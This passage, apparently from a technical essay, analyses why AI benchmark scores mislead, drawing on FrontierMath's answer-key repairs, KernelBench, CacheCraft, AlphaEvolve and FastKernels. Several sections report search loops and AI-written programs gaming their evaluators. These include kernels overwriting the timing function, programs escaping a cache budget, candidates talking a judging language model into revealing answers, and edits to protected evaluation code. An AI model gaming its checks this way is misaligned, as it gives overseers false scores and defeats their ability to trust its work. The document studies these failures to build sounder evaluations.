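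The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch found that four widely used testing libraries word the GPQA Diamond prompt differently and set different default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. But the difference between 74% and 80% was not statistically significant. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch saw variation of this size even when it repeated the test with the same software. The six-point range may therefore be noise rather than an effect of the prompt.

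Scaffolds matter more on tasks where a model has to act, such as repairing software, because they determine which tools the model can use. Epoch found that scaffolds had an especially large effect on weaker models.

The biggest differences came from API providers, the companies that run openly available models on their own machines and sell access. Some rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or truncated answers, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. These faults have little to do with how much science GLM-4.6 knows. Epoch's scoring rule also widened the range, because a request that still failed after up to three retries counted as a wrong answer. The researchers chose this rule to show how providers complicate testing. Epoch normally clears such errors before it reports scores on its public site. The range of more than 40 points therefore indicates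 what can happen when nobody checks for failed requests, and a tester who does check should see a much smaller range.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, failed to send Amazon Bedrock the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons before answering. The model then performed equally well at all three levels of effort. The fault would have been hard to notice from a single score, and a researcher who relied on those results would have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference.

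### When an error reverses a comparison

Suppose that candidate 1 is really better than candidate 2. With B again for the measured score and C for competence, the measured difference is

B₁ − B₂ = (C₁ − C₂) + (e₁ − e₂),

where e = B − C is each candidate's error. The order reverses when e₂ − e₁ is larger than C₁ − C₂, while an equal error on both sides cancels out.

Testing models in different scaffolds can easily distort a comparison between them. If one model is 5 points better than another, but the weaker one is tested in a scaffold that raises its score by 11 points, the weaker model will appear to lead by 6. Using the same scaffold for both removes that source of error, and Epoch AI recommends this for comparing models. But a standard scaffold may not produce either model's best performance. To measure the most that current systems can do, Epoch recommends testing them in leading products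 such as Anthropic's Claude Code, although this makes direct comparison harder.

Provider faults can also bias comparisons between models. Epoch found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A comparison made in the first days after a release is therefore likely to understate the new model's performance, when public interest in its scores is greatest.

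Wrong answer keys can leave an order intact even though they cost better candidates more. Suppose a share q of the problems have wrong keys, no candidate gets credit for them, and they are no easier or harder than the rest. Each candidate's expected score is then

B = (1 − q)C.

The gap between two candidates shrinks by the same factor, 1 − q, so when q is 0.4, a real lead of 10 points becomes a lead of 6. The order of the candidates doesn't change, but random variation can more easily hide it.

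In an optimisation loop, all candidates normally run in the same harness with the same settings, so a constant error won't affect which one the loop promotes, but an error that starts partway through can. If a provider begins to cut off answers in the fortieth round, the loop compares damaged new scores with a best score from before the fault and will reject real improvements. Somebody then has to rescore the candidates rejected during the fault, as well as restart the faulty service.

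The same problem can arise on a public leaderboard. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) for each FrontierMath problem, because more and more models were exceeding the old limit. It then reran only some recent, high-performing models. Older models that had often reached the old limit may therefore still have scores that are too low.

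### How Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath

Each FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, often a whole number. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the evaluator awards one point or none. An error in the problem statement or the answer key can therefore make the problem useless.

The number of known errors grew over time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that the original release estimated errors in 7% of problems, including ambiguous statements and faults in the answer key or checking script. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

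Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes in the corrected version, which came out on 12 June. In the three lower tiers, Epoch fixed 123 problems and dropped another five. In Tier 4, it fixed 12 and dropped seven. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), leaving 338 in the new version.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Wrong answer keys and faulty problem statements would produce this pattern if they mostly denied models points they deserved. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the new version, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

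The revision meets both conditions for repairing a scoring anomaly. Epoch identified the faulty problems, and the new version still tests whether a model can find definite answers to very hard mathematical questions. This is slightly less certain for Tier 4, which lost 7 of its 50 problems. If those were unusually hard, the remaining set is a little easier than its designers intended.

Tracking progress over time also requires comparing scores across the two versions, but old and new scores are not directly comparable because the old scale effectively stopped well short of 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how Epoch adjusts for this in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks. Epoch puts the old error rates at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, so it divides the old scores by 0.57 and 0.60 respectively to make the highest possible score 100%. GPT-5.4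 Pro's old scores of 50% and 38% become about 88% and 63%. If a model has taken both versions, the index uses only the new score.

Dividing in this way relies on the assumptions behind B = (1 − q)C, which may not hold. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. Dividing 35% by 0.60 gives only about 58%. The faulty problems may have been relatively easy for GPT-5.5. But the post's figures come from different dates and partly from a secondary leaderboard, the settings may have changed, and the new score has a margin of about 7 points either way. Rescaled scores can show a broad trend, but not which of two similar models is better.

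Press coverage doesn't always make even this adjustment. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath’s toughest problems* compares Fable 5's result with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026, which must come from the old version. Rescaling raises that score, but it stays below 17%. The improvement is still enormous, so the comparison doesn't mislead readers here, though it could have if the two models' scores had been closer.

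Two models tested on the new version under the same settings can be compared without rescaling, and a large gap between two old scores probably still indicates which model is better. Anyone with the results for individual problems can also compare scores across the two versions using only the 203 problems that Epoch neither corrected nor removed. That comparison avoids the known errors but is less precise because it uses fewer problems.

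### Mistaking a fault for a result, and a result for a fault

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is a claim whose reliability depends on how, where and when it was measured. They draw partly on their experience building a 3,700-line harness to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks, and made or nearly made both kinds of mistake.

One part of the harness was written in Python and another in Go. The two parts interpreted a result differently, and a default value on one side hid the verdict that the other had computed, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Neither the software's automated tests nor an inspection of its output revealed the fault. The team found it only by examining the database in detail.

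While the fault lasted, a recorded success was no evidence that a script had worked, because working and failing scripts were equally likely to receive one. An optimisation loop using that verdict could have kept building on programs that didn't run. The fault was still a scoring anomaly. Once the team found the mismatch, it could make both parts use the same meaning, and the verdict would again indicate whether a script had succeeded.

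In the other case, scores repeatedly stopped at 90.5% of the best known result, and the team suspected that the harness was imposing a limit. In fact, the language model kept choosing the same embedding model, a component that turns text into lists of numbers, and that component always led to the same maximum. The harness had measured the agents' solutions correctly, so adjusting it to remove the limit would have introduced an error.

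A repeated value is weak evidence of a software fault when the candidates share something that could also produce it. It is just as easy to miss a real fault, because a faulty verdict may look normal. Gilda and Gilda report on only one harness, so their paper can't show how often false alarms or missed faults occur. It does show that ordinary software tests can miss a fault that affects every failure.

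They also revised their harness's output format 13 times in five weeks. Without version numbers, an analysis script can silently combine scores recorded under incompatible rules.

### Whether many small errors amount to a deeper failure

A critic may reasonably object that errors in 42% of a benchmark's problems are more than local faults. On this view, once errors are common enough, they show that the whole evaluation has failed, and calling them anomalies is misleading.

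The number of scoring errors matters less for a comparison than whether they are correlated with the property being compared. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the problems on a benchmark and another can solve 57%. If 40% of the problems are faulty and neither model gets credit for them, the expected scores are 36% and 34.2%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model is still ahead. If instead only 4% of the problems are faulty, but the weaker model gets credit for all of them without solving any and the stronger model gains nothing, the weaker model scores 61% and the stronger one 60%, which reverses their order.

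KernelBench's loose tolerance is an error of the second kind, because an output of zeros passes on only a few problems but this benefits programs that skip the computation. This kind of error is more dangerous in an optimisation loop, because the loop can start building on a single candidate that exploits the faulty items.

Even uncorrelated errors reduce the number of problems that provide useful information. In FrontierMath, only 203 of 350 problems needed no change. If the other 147 provided no useful information, the standard error of an estimate of a model's ability would be about 1.3 times (the square root of 350/203) as large as with 350 sound problems. Differences between similar models become harder to detect, and any claim about a model's absolute level of ability is wrong until somebody corrects for the error rate.

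The critic has a stronger case about the process that produced the errors. Early estimates put FrontierMath's error rate at about 5% to 7%, but the later audit led to changes in 42% of the problems. The original reviewers must have missed most of the faults, so there is good reason to suspect that some remain. A high error count should lower confidence in the problems that passed, though it doesn't establish that the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

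The AI reviewers in the audit may have found errors mainly by getting an answer that differed from the key. If so, they would have been less likely to notice a wrong key that matched their own mistakes. Human review of the flagged problems would remove false alarms but wouldn't find unflagged errors. The remaining errors would then tend to reward models that reason like the reviewers, and even a few could distort the ranking. Mathematicians could check for this by working through a random sample of the unflagged problems without seeing the key or any model's answer.

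## Evaluation-boundary problems: what the evaluator does not check, cover or protect

Some scores are misleading even when every answer key is right and every run goes as planned. The ReLU kernel with the 374-fold speed-up would have scored much the same on a second run, because the test inputs included no negative numbers. Any other kernel could have benefited from the same omission.

An evaluation-boundary problem is a gap of this sort between score and target, and it comes from something the evaluator does not check, cover or protect. Two formulas show where the gap can open. For a candidate x, let C(x) be its real value to users and B(x) its score:

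C(x) = Σₜ p(t) v(x, t), if x meets every requirement in R

B(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ b(x, tᵢ), if x meets every requirement in R′

Here t is a condition of use, such as an input or a machine, p(t) is how often it occurs, and v(x, t) is how well the candidate then serves its users. The evaluator tries the candidate under N test conditions and takes a measurement b each time. R is the list of requirements that users have, and R′ is the list that the evaluator enforces. The two formulas can come apart in four ways:

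| Kind of problem | Difference between score and target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unenforced requirement | R′ leaves out a requirement that is in R | Scoring a file compressor without checking the size of its files |
| Unsampled conditions | Conditions that occur in use can never come up in the tests | Testing ReLU without negative numbers |
| Target beyond the measured quantity | b measures something other than v | Timing one kernel to find out how fast a whole model runs |
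| Unprotected evaluator | x can change how the evaluator computes B | Letting a program reach the clock that times it |

A larger sample of tests reduces the overfitting that Gallego's bound describes, but it doesn't cover conditions that the sampling excludes. If a benchmark draws its ReLU inputs only from the range 0 to 1, a million more draws will still include no negative numbers.

### Requirements that the evaluator does not enforce

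When a language model reads a prompt, it stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and consults them each time it writes another token. For long prompts, this KV cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that decide which parts of the cache to discard before the model begins its answer. Their method, CacheCraft, uses OpenEvolve, an open-source engine similar to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate program contains one function that rates the tokens and another that selects which to keep. Its score is the model's accuracy with the reduced cache on RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding a fact buried in a long text.

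Users of such a program want an accurate model and a small cache. The evaluator measured accuracy but did not count the tokens each candidate kept. In two of four 500-round searches, the winning program scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scores 95.7 with the whole cache, and this near-match made Poudel and colleagues suspicious. They checked which tokens the two programs kept and found that both kept all of them.

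This happened because a mutation removed one step from the code. Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens and the program may keep 480. The original code reordered the token numbers so that the 480 highest-rated came last, then cut the list to those 480. Without the cut, the function returned all 4,000 numbers in a new order, and the surrounding code kept every token. Since keeping everything loses no information, hardly any program that discarded tokens could have scored higher.

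Poudel and colleagues repaired the evaluator so that, if a program selects tokens one by one, its list must contain exactly the permitted number, all from the prompt and without duplicates. The evaluator treats a violation as an invalid output instead of giving it a low score, so the program can't enter the archive from which the search draws its parents. The researchers then restored the missing cut in both programs and retested them at the same setting. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 69.2 for ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed method, and 84.6 for FRC, the best program that CacheCraft found.

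Two programs 41 points apart had therefore shared a score of 95.6, so the missing count had distorted the programs' ranking as well as their scores. The corrected scores don't show how well those searches would have done with the count in place from the start. Once a program keeps every token, how it rates them no longer affects its score, so the search stops selecting for good ratings.

The second incident happened in a longer search of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache, within about half a point of FRC. By round 1,264, a program from another line of descent had overtaken it, scoring 95.6, again by leaving out the cut. This time the mutation was in code that the search wasn't supposed to change. Comments in the file marked the editable part, but OpenEvolve did not enforce them, and its standard prompt to the language model did not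 mention them. A working count would have rejected this program too, so the search evidently ran without one. Poudel and colleagues threw out the later result and reported the program from round 1,073.

Based on these incidents, they recommend treating any exploit a search finds as a sign that the evaluator lacks a check, and adding that check instead of abandoning the search space. They also advise testing the output's length, shape and range of values directly instead of relying on the accuracy score to reveal violations. For OpenEvolve, they propose rejecting any edit outside the marked region and telling the language model that such edits will not count.

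The rule works well when the missing requirement is as easy to state and test as a count, but adding one check doesn't show that the list is complete. CacheCraft's revised conditions may still have a gap. Some programs, including FRC, keep or drop tokens in blocks of 20, so the number they keep can't match the budget exactly. For these programs, Poudel and colleagues require at least one token number, no duplicates, all numbers within range, and the same count for every prompt in a batch. None of these conditions limits how many tokens a program keeps. A program that keeps every token could therefore pass unless the code that selects the blocks respects the budget and mutations can't reach that code, and the second incident showed that mutations could reach protected code. An upper limit of the budget plus one block would remove the doubt.

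A verifier can also enforce a weaker version of the right requirement. Georgiev and colleagues mention verifiers that tested a property such as positivity at only a finite set of points, although it must hold everywhere. A function can pass such a test and still be negative between the points.

Georgiev and colleagues had a related difficulty with the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve, which asked for a function that scores well on a formula involving integrals. A computer estimates an integral from the function's values at selected points, and the estimate is reliable only if the function is fairly regular between them. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one whose integrals were estimated wrongly, giving an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width.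 Searches with this restriction improved the known bounds on similar problems, and the integrals of step functions are easy to compute exactly. Unlike the CacheCraft rule, which adds a check, this restriction narrows the search space. That is reasonable when nobody can write a reliable check for every function, as long as the narrower space still contains good solutions.

An approximate check is harmless if someone can show that the approximation doesn't affect the result. AlphaEvolve also worked on the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Computer arithmetic has limited precision, so the evaluator usually can't confirm that the overlap is exactly zero. Georgiev and colleagues accepted arrangements with a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, because simple mathematical results then guarantee that an arrangement with no overlap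 exists nearby. Their new record of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions therefore doesn't depend on the tolerance.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

Before CacheCraft found FRC, its searches scored programs with only 12% of the cache discarded. The best program reached 85.5 on RULER at that setting. When Poudel and colleagues tested it with more of the cache discarded, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods at 25% and about 40 points behind at 83%. The program had kept to its budget and its original score was correct, but with only 12% discarded, a poor choice of tokens did limited damage.

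They responded by moving the search to 83% and giving the programs better information about each token. The search that produced FRC used one model and one text length at that setting, but FRC also ranked first among the methods compared on a second model, at double the text length, and at every setting from 75% upwards. So the new conditions seem to have worked for the kind of task in RULER. But FRC did badly on multiple-choice questions about long books. With half the cache discarded, the model's accuracy was 4%, compared with 38% for a rival method and 40% for the full cache. Poudel and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. Guessing should also score higher than 4%, so the model may have failed to give usable answers at all. But the team could not have detected the failure from RULER scores, however many RULER questions they had used.

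Leaving conditions out of an evaluation is a problem only when someone claims more than the remaining conditions support. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for one square in each row and column. Their prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but they scored it only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for all of those, including the competition's case, n = 2025, which needs 2,112 tiles. On other grid sizes, one of its programs was only sometimes optimal. Georgiev and colleagues report this and limit their claim to perfect squares, so their score isn't misleading. However, a user who took the prompt as a description of the result would wrongly expect a general method.

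For the omission to matter, the program must also behave differently in the untested conditions. Gallego's kernel experiments used three test configurations, which leave out almost every condition of use, but this does no harm if the program treats all configurations alike.

### Targets beyond the measured quantity

A kernel can be correct and properly timed but still useless to someone who wants a faster model. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by scoring the same kernels twice. In the kernel-level test, a new kernel runs beside the one it would replace, using input sizes recorded from real models at work. In the end-to-end test, an agent's kernels go into complete models, which then handle real requests. Both tests compare the new kernels with those in the software that companies use to serve models, a harder standard than the plain PyTorch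 code in many benchmarks.

Five AI agents spent a total of 6,900 hours writing kernels for 11 models. Kernel-level speed-ups of 1.6 to 6.6× produced speed-ups of at most 1.25× end to end.

Simple arithmetic could explain much of that loss, even if every kernel works and its speed-up is real. A model that runs 1.25 times as fast takes 20% less time. Under the savings formula that Agarwal and colleagues use, speeding up some operations 6.6-fold saves that 20% if they originally took about 24% of the running time. The share of running time that can be improved this way also tends to shrink as language models grow. Agarwal and colleagues measured 16.8% in a model with 14 billion parameters and 8.9% in one with 70 billion.

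The other main result of FastKernels is that only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly when Oliaro and colleagues put them into the models unchanged. The kernels' small share of running time can explain why speed-ups disappeared, but not why a model produced wrong output. Each kernel had passed its tests alone, and those tests did not include the conditions inside a working model, such as other new kernels running alongside. The correctness failures are therefore partly a case of unsampled conditions, while the lost speed-ups are a case of a target beyond the measured quantity.

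Oliaro and colleagues tested kernels in combination. They found that 37% of the winning kernels for whole model layers broke when the same agents' kernels for smaller operations were also active. The agents then rewrote the layer kernels on top of a fixed set of kernels for the smaller operations, and the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80. The agents could evidently write many kernels that worked together, but the original tests did not reward them for doing so.

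The 20% figure may understate how often individual kernels work, because one bad kernel can make a whole set fail. If a set contained ten kernels and their failures were independent, a 20% success rate for sets would mean that about 85% of the kernels worked.

A whole model's output also needs a different kind of correctness check, since two correct runs of the same model can differ slightly. Oliaro and colleagues run the unmodified model twice and measure how far the outputs differ on each sample. The value that 95% of these differences stay below becomes the allowance g. A difference d gets full credit if it is no larger than g, and no credit from a fixed limit f = 0.5 upwards. In between,

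credit = (f − d) / (f − g).

The modified model passes if its average credit is at least 0.9. With an allowance of 0.02, for example, a constant difference of up to 0.068 would pass. The tolerance therefore reflects how much each model varies by itself, unlike a single fixed number for all models.

The kernel-level scores also ranked the agents wrongly. Claude Code did at least as well as another agent, KDA, at every level of the kernel tests, but KDA scored three times as high end to end. The standard end-to-end score multiplies speed-up, correctness and the share of models that run properly. Since no speed-up exceeded 1.25×, most of KDA's lead probably came from kernels that worked rather than faster ones. Selecting on the kernel-level score would have done little to favour those working kernels.

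Even so, a loop can't easily use the end-to-end test in every round, because running complete models takes far longer than timing a kernel. Oliaro and colleagues keep the kernel-level test to give the agents quick feedback, and rank them on the end-to-end result. This is reasonable as long as nobody reports the kernel-level score as a measure of how fast a model will run.

### Evaluators that candidates can influence

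A candidate can also raise its score by interfering with the scoring procedure itself, as the kernels in SOL-ExecBench did when they overwrote the timing function. CacheCraft's second incident is partly a case of this, because the mutation changed code that the evaluation relied on and that the search should not have been able to edit. Such weaknesses are common in benchmarks for AI agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular benchmarks, found 219 design flaws of several kinds and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a task.

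Adding test cases doesn't help when a candidate can control the result of a test, because it can usually control the results of the added tests too. The designer has to separate the candidate from whatever decides its score.

That is hard when a language model takes part in the evaluation, since the candidate has to communicate with it. In one of two such experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. After a while, the best programs were those that got the model to reveal the answer. Georgiev and colleagues then allowed only yes-or-no replies, which prevented this, but the model still answered many of the harder questions incorrectly.

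The other experiment was a logic puzzle in which language models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions. AlphaEvolve first tried clearer wording, which raised the average to $94. Later programs reached the full $110 by getting the guards to abandon their roles. The guards' confusion was an ordinary error with no bias towards cheating, but better logic could not recover the missing $27, while manipulating the evaluator could. A noisy evaluator can encourage exploitation in this way whenever candidates can influence the noise.

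### How selection changes a local flaw

KernelBench's tolerance is a difficult case for the definition because the flaw seems to affect so few problems. An output of zeros passes on the four problems where every correct value is below 0.01, the tolerance for the low-precision number format bf16. In the more precise fp32, the tolerance is 0.0001, and zeros pass on only two of the four.

| Problem | Largest correct value | Zeros pass in bf16 | Zeros pass in fp32 |
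|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Fixing just these problems is easy. Agarwal and colleagues left all four out of their results. They also found the same flaw in a first draft of their own benchmark for recommendation systems, where the largest correct value for one problem was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. They rescaled the starting values, and afterwards even the worst of the 12 problems had values 38.9 times the tolerance.

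Such a repair may be enough for kernels that nobody has selected for their benchmark scores. The two faulty kernels that passed because of the tolerance were both attempts at the softmax problem. One left most of its output unwritten. The other split each row into pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece separately, so a row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its values averaged about 0.001, which was far too large but still within the tolerance, and its 1.741× speed-up was believable enough to count as the team's best result for two days. When Agarwal and colleagues checked the other claimed speed-ups with stricter tests, they downgraded three, all because of timing. On this evidence, the flaw behaved like a scoring anomaly, because the affected items could be identified and the repair made the remaining scores meaningful again.

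When an optimisation loop selects the kernels, dropping four problems would no longer be enough to ensure that a passing kernel does the whole computation. The loop keeps any kernel that saves time and stays within 0.01 of the right answer. Writing zeros is the most extreme way to do this, but on a problem with ordinary-sized values, a kernel could also leave out any part of the calculation that changes each result by less than 0.01. Nobody can list the affected problems in advance, because they depend on which shortcuts the loop tries.

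The rule itself then has to change. Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the correct output:

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02

Here y is the correct output, ŷ is the kernel's output, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. If ŷ is zero everywhere, the left side equals 1 however large or small the values in y are, so the kernel fails. They also limit the largest single error, compare how much of the output the kernel has filled in, and test known properties of the answer, such as softmax rows that add up to 1. A loop could still exploit the 2% error that the test allows, but it could no longer pass by skipping the computation entirely.

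The same line of code, such as one that sets an error tolerance, can cause a scoring anomaly in one use and an evaluation-boundary problem in another. This is because the two categories describe what it takes to restore a claim, and restoring a claim about unselected kernels takes less than restoring one about kernels that have survived a hundred rounds of selection. If the tolerance were instead called an evaluation-boundary problem from the start, because it never measured relative error, designers would not have to guess how people will use the benchmark. But every numerical check allows some error, so almost every benchmark would then have an evaluation-boundary problem, whether or not a candidate could gain from it.

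Agarwal and colleagues did not run a search against the tolerance, so the prediction about what a loop would find is based on how selection works, not on an experiment. They point out that KernelBench's graded scores make it tempting to use the benchmark as a training reward. A designer who expects that use should replace the tolerance before the first run.

### A simpler definition and where it fails

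One possible definition of the two categories looks only at the rule and how the evaluator applied it. A scoring anomaly would be a right rule applied wrongly, and an evaluation-boundary problem would be a wrong rule applied correctly. Anyone who can read the evaluator's code could then classify a fault without knowing about the candidates. This definition gives sensible results for the ReLU kernel and for CacheCraft's missing count.

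Evaluator tampering doesn't fit the simpler definition. Suppose a benchmark scores programs by running time, which is exactly what its users care about, and one program alters the clock. Under the simpler definition, this is a scoring anomaly, because the rule is right and the evaluator failed to apply it. But running the program again would produce the same false time, and any other program with access to the clock could alter it too. The team has to move the clock out of the programs' reach before it can trust any fast time.

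Faulty unit tests cause the opposite mistake. Suppose a programming benchmark accepts a calendar program only if it passes 50 tests, one of which wrongly expects February 1900 to have 29 days instead of 28. A correct program would fail. The evaluator applied its rule correctly but the rule was wrong, so this is an evaluation-boundary problem under the simpler definition. Abandoning or redesigning the benchmark would waste effort, though, because correcting that one number and rerunning the test on the stored programs would produce scores that measure what they were intended to measure.

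FastKernels fits neither half of the simpler definition. Timing a kernel is a good rule for measuring the kernel's speed, and the evaluator can apply it without error. The score misleads only when someone uses it to predict the speed of a whole model.

The word "rule" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either the test as written or what its author intended. If the rule for the calendar program was "give the right number of days", the faulty test misapplied it, and the case becomes an anomaly. But by the same reasoning, KernelBench's rule was "compute softmax" and the tolerance misapplied it, so few cases would count as evaluation-boundary problems. A definition based on repair avoids this ambiguity, but it requires an investigator to work out which candidates a fault can affect before classifying it.

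### How a flaw spreads to later candidates

An evolutionary loop can spread an exploit quickly. Suppose 1 program in 100 contains one, the loop selects such programs as parents three times as often as others, and their offspring always inherit it. If each generation replaces the last, the ratio of programs with the exploit to programs without it triples every generation. After five generations, about 71% of programs contain it.

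Real loops have features that slow this process or let an exploit spread in other ways. CacheCraft divides its programs into separate groups and sorts each group's archive into slots by program length and by how much the code differs from the rest. A new program competes only for its own slot, so one high scorer can't replace everything at once. But each request to the language model includes several archived programs besides the parent, and some programs move between groups at regular intervals, so an exploit can reach programs that don't descend from the one where it first appeared.

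A flaw can do damage without spreading to other programs. In CacheCraft's second incident, the flawed program from round 1,264 came from a different group and line of descent than the promising program from round 1,073. It took first place because it scored higher, and the search did not keep the earlier, legitimate program. The flawed program's score was practically equal to that of the full cache, so later programs that really discarded tokens had almost no chance of retaking first place. The remaining rounds could still have produced good programs, but the score would not have identified them as the best.

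To stop a flaw early, a team needs a check that runs during the search. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could perform a task, given the data it must move and the arithmetic it must do. They call this the speed-of-light bound. A kernel that finishes sooner can't have done all the work. If they had not filtered out kernels that gamed the benchmark, they would have reported speed-ups up to 1.9 times too high on 59 KernelBench problems.

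The bound depends on accurate hardware figures. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar estimate for one step in training a language model, which has to move 88 gigabytes of data. At about 1.5 terabytes per second, this should take 59 milliseconds, but they measured 56. A check that rejected everything faster than the estimate would have flagged ordinary, working code. Such a check also misses exploits that run at plausible speeds, and the softmax kernel at 1.741× was probably one of these. Hari and colleagues therefore also have a language model review the code against a description of the work each kernel should do.

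Their agents also summarise the results of earlier attempts and store the lessons in long-term memory. Notes like these could pass on an exploit even if no later kernel reuses the code, because a note that a certain change made a kernel much faster would be accurate as a report of the score. If a team removes flagged kernels only from its final results, its published figures will be correct, but later attempts may already have copied the trick from the notes.

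## Tests that tell the two apart

An investigator with a surprising score doesn't yet know how to make it meaningful again. Seven tests can narrow down the cause. The easiest only requires running the same program again, while the hardest requires working out how the program earned its score. Any of them can mislead when used alone, because a scoring anomaly and an evaluation-boundary problem sometimes produce the same result.

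### Measure again

Rerunning a candidate under the same conditions shows whether its score came from chance or a temporary fault. If it did, the new score should be closer to normal. A score that comes from something the evaluator doesn't check should stay about the same.

The investigator first needs to know how much scores vary between repeated runs. Gallego measured four of the starting kernels in his experiments eight times each. For three of them, the standard deviation was between 0.1% and 0.6% of the score, so a 5% improvement would be well outside the noise. For the fourth, it was about 10%, because the kernel finished in a millisecond or less and small timing errors mattered more. A single result 5% faster for that kernel could easily be noise.

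A repeatable score can still be a scoring anomaly. A wrong answer key gives the same wrong mark every time, and so does a harness that records every failure as a success. An exploit may also work only some of the time, such as when a program has to persuade a language model to reveal an answer. A second measurement therefore mainly helps rule out chance.

### Repair and rescore

An investigator who suspects a particular fault can fix it and rescore the stored candidates. If the problem is a scoring anomaly, the scores that depended on the fault change, and the metric again supports the claim it was meant to support. If it is an evaluation-boundary problem, the misleading scores remain, or they fall only until further optimisation produces them in another way.

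Rescoring takes little work if the team has kept the candidates' answers. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build inexpensive evaluators that would reproduce the results of 14 established benchmarks. The agent running Grok 4.7 built one in which six of the 20 questions on professional tasks carried 93.87% of the weight. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same answers with every question weighted equally, the results for coding and professional tasks came much closer to those of the established benchmarks. But the evaluator put pairs of models in the right order about as often as before, roughly three times in four. The weights were a local fault that distorted the level of the scores, but most of the ranking errors had some other cause.

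A repair is also informative when it changes almost nothing. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model judge whether AI customer-service agents had handled requests correctly. The judge passed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change it should have refused. It might have missed crucial details, because it had read transcripts shortened to fit a length limit, which 57 of the 120 conversations that people had also labelled exceeded. Im ran the judge again on complete transcripts, and it still passed ten of the 11, so the length limit was not the main problem.

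Finding a fault doesn't show that it caused the result. Im also tested gates, which check an agent's proposed database change before it goes through. In one retail conversation, a gate kept rejecting a valid change because it read only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status appeared at character 950. Such faults might explain why retail results tended to be worse with the gates on, although that difference was not statistically significant. Im confirmed the fault in only two conversations and did not rerun the experiment with it fixed.

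As in the CacheCraft case, rescoring stored candidates also can't show what a search with a sound evaluator would have produced.

### Submit a candidate that does nothing useful

A candidate that does no useful work should score no better than the evaluator's minimum. If it scores well on a few items, those items may have local faults, but if it scores well on most, the evaluator probably isn't checking for the property users care about.

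*EvalResearchBench* includes a check of this kind on its own metrics. Its candidates are themselves evaluators, so the useless candidate was an evaluator that gave every model a score of 0.5 without running any of them. The first metric compares an evaluator's scores, x, with an established benchmark's scores, y:

Score = 100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average scores, Var measures how much each set varies, and Cov measures how much the two sets rise and fall together. Identical sets of scores give a Score of 100. If every x is 0.5, x can't rise or fall with y, so the covariance and the Score are both zero. The second metric, pairwise agreement, is the percentage of pairs of models that the evaluator puts in the same order as the benchmark, with half credit for a tie. An evaluator that ties every pair gets 50%.

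The useless evaluator scored 0 and 50%, so the baseline for pairwise agreement is 50%. The best evaluator built by an agent reached 74.87%. The established benchmarks contradict one another so often that no single set of rankings could exceed 91.20%. The best evaluator therefore got about 60% of the way from the baseline to the highest possible score.

Comparing a metric with a rule that always gives the same answer can also show that a high figure means little. Im compared four automated evaluators with human judgements of whether an agent had followed company policy. The evaluators matched the human verdict in an estimated 60% to 67% of conversations, but a rule that always answered "compliant" would have matched it in 69%. The benchmark's own scoring did better than a fixed answer at judging whether the agent had handled the request correctly, matching human judgements 82% of the time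 compared with 57%.

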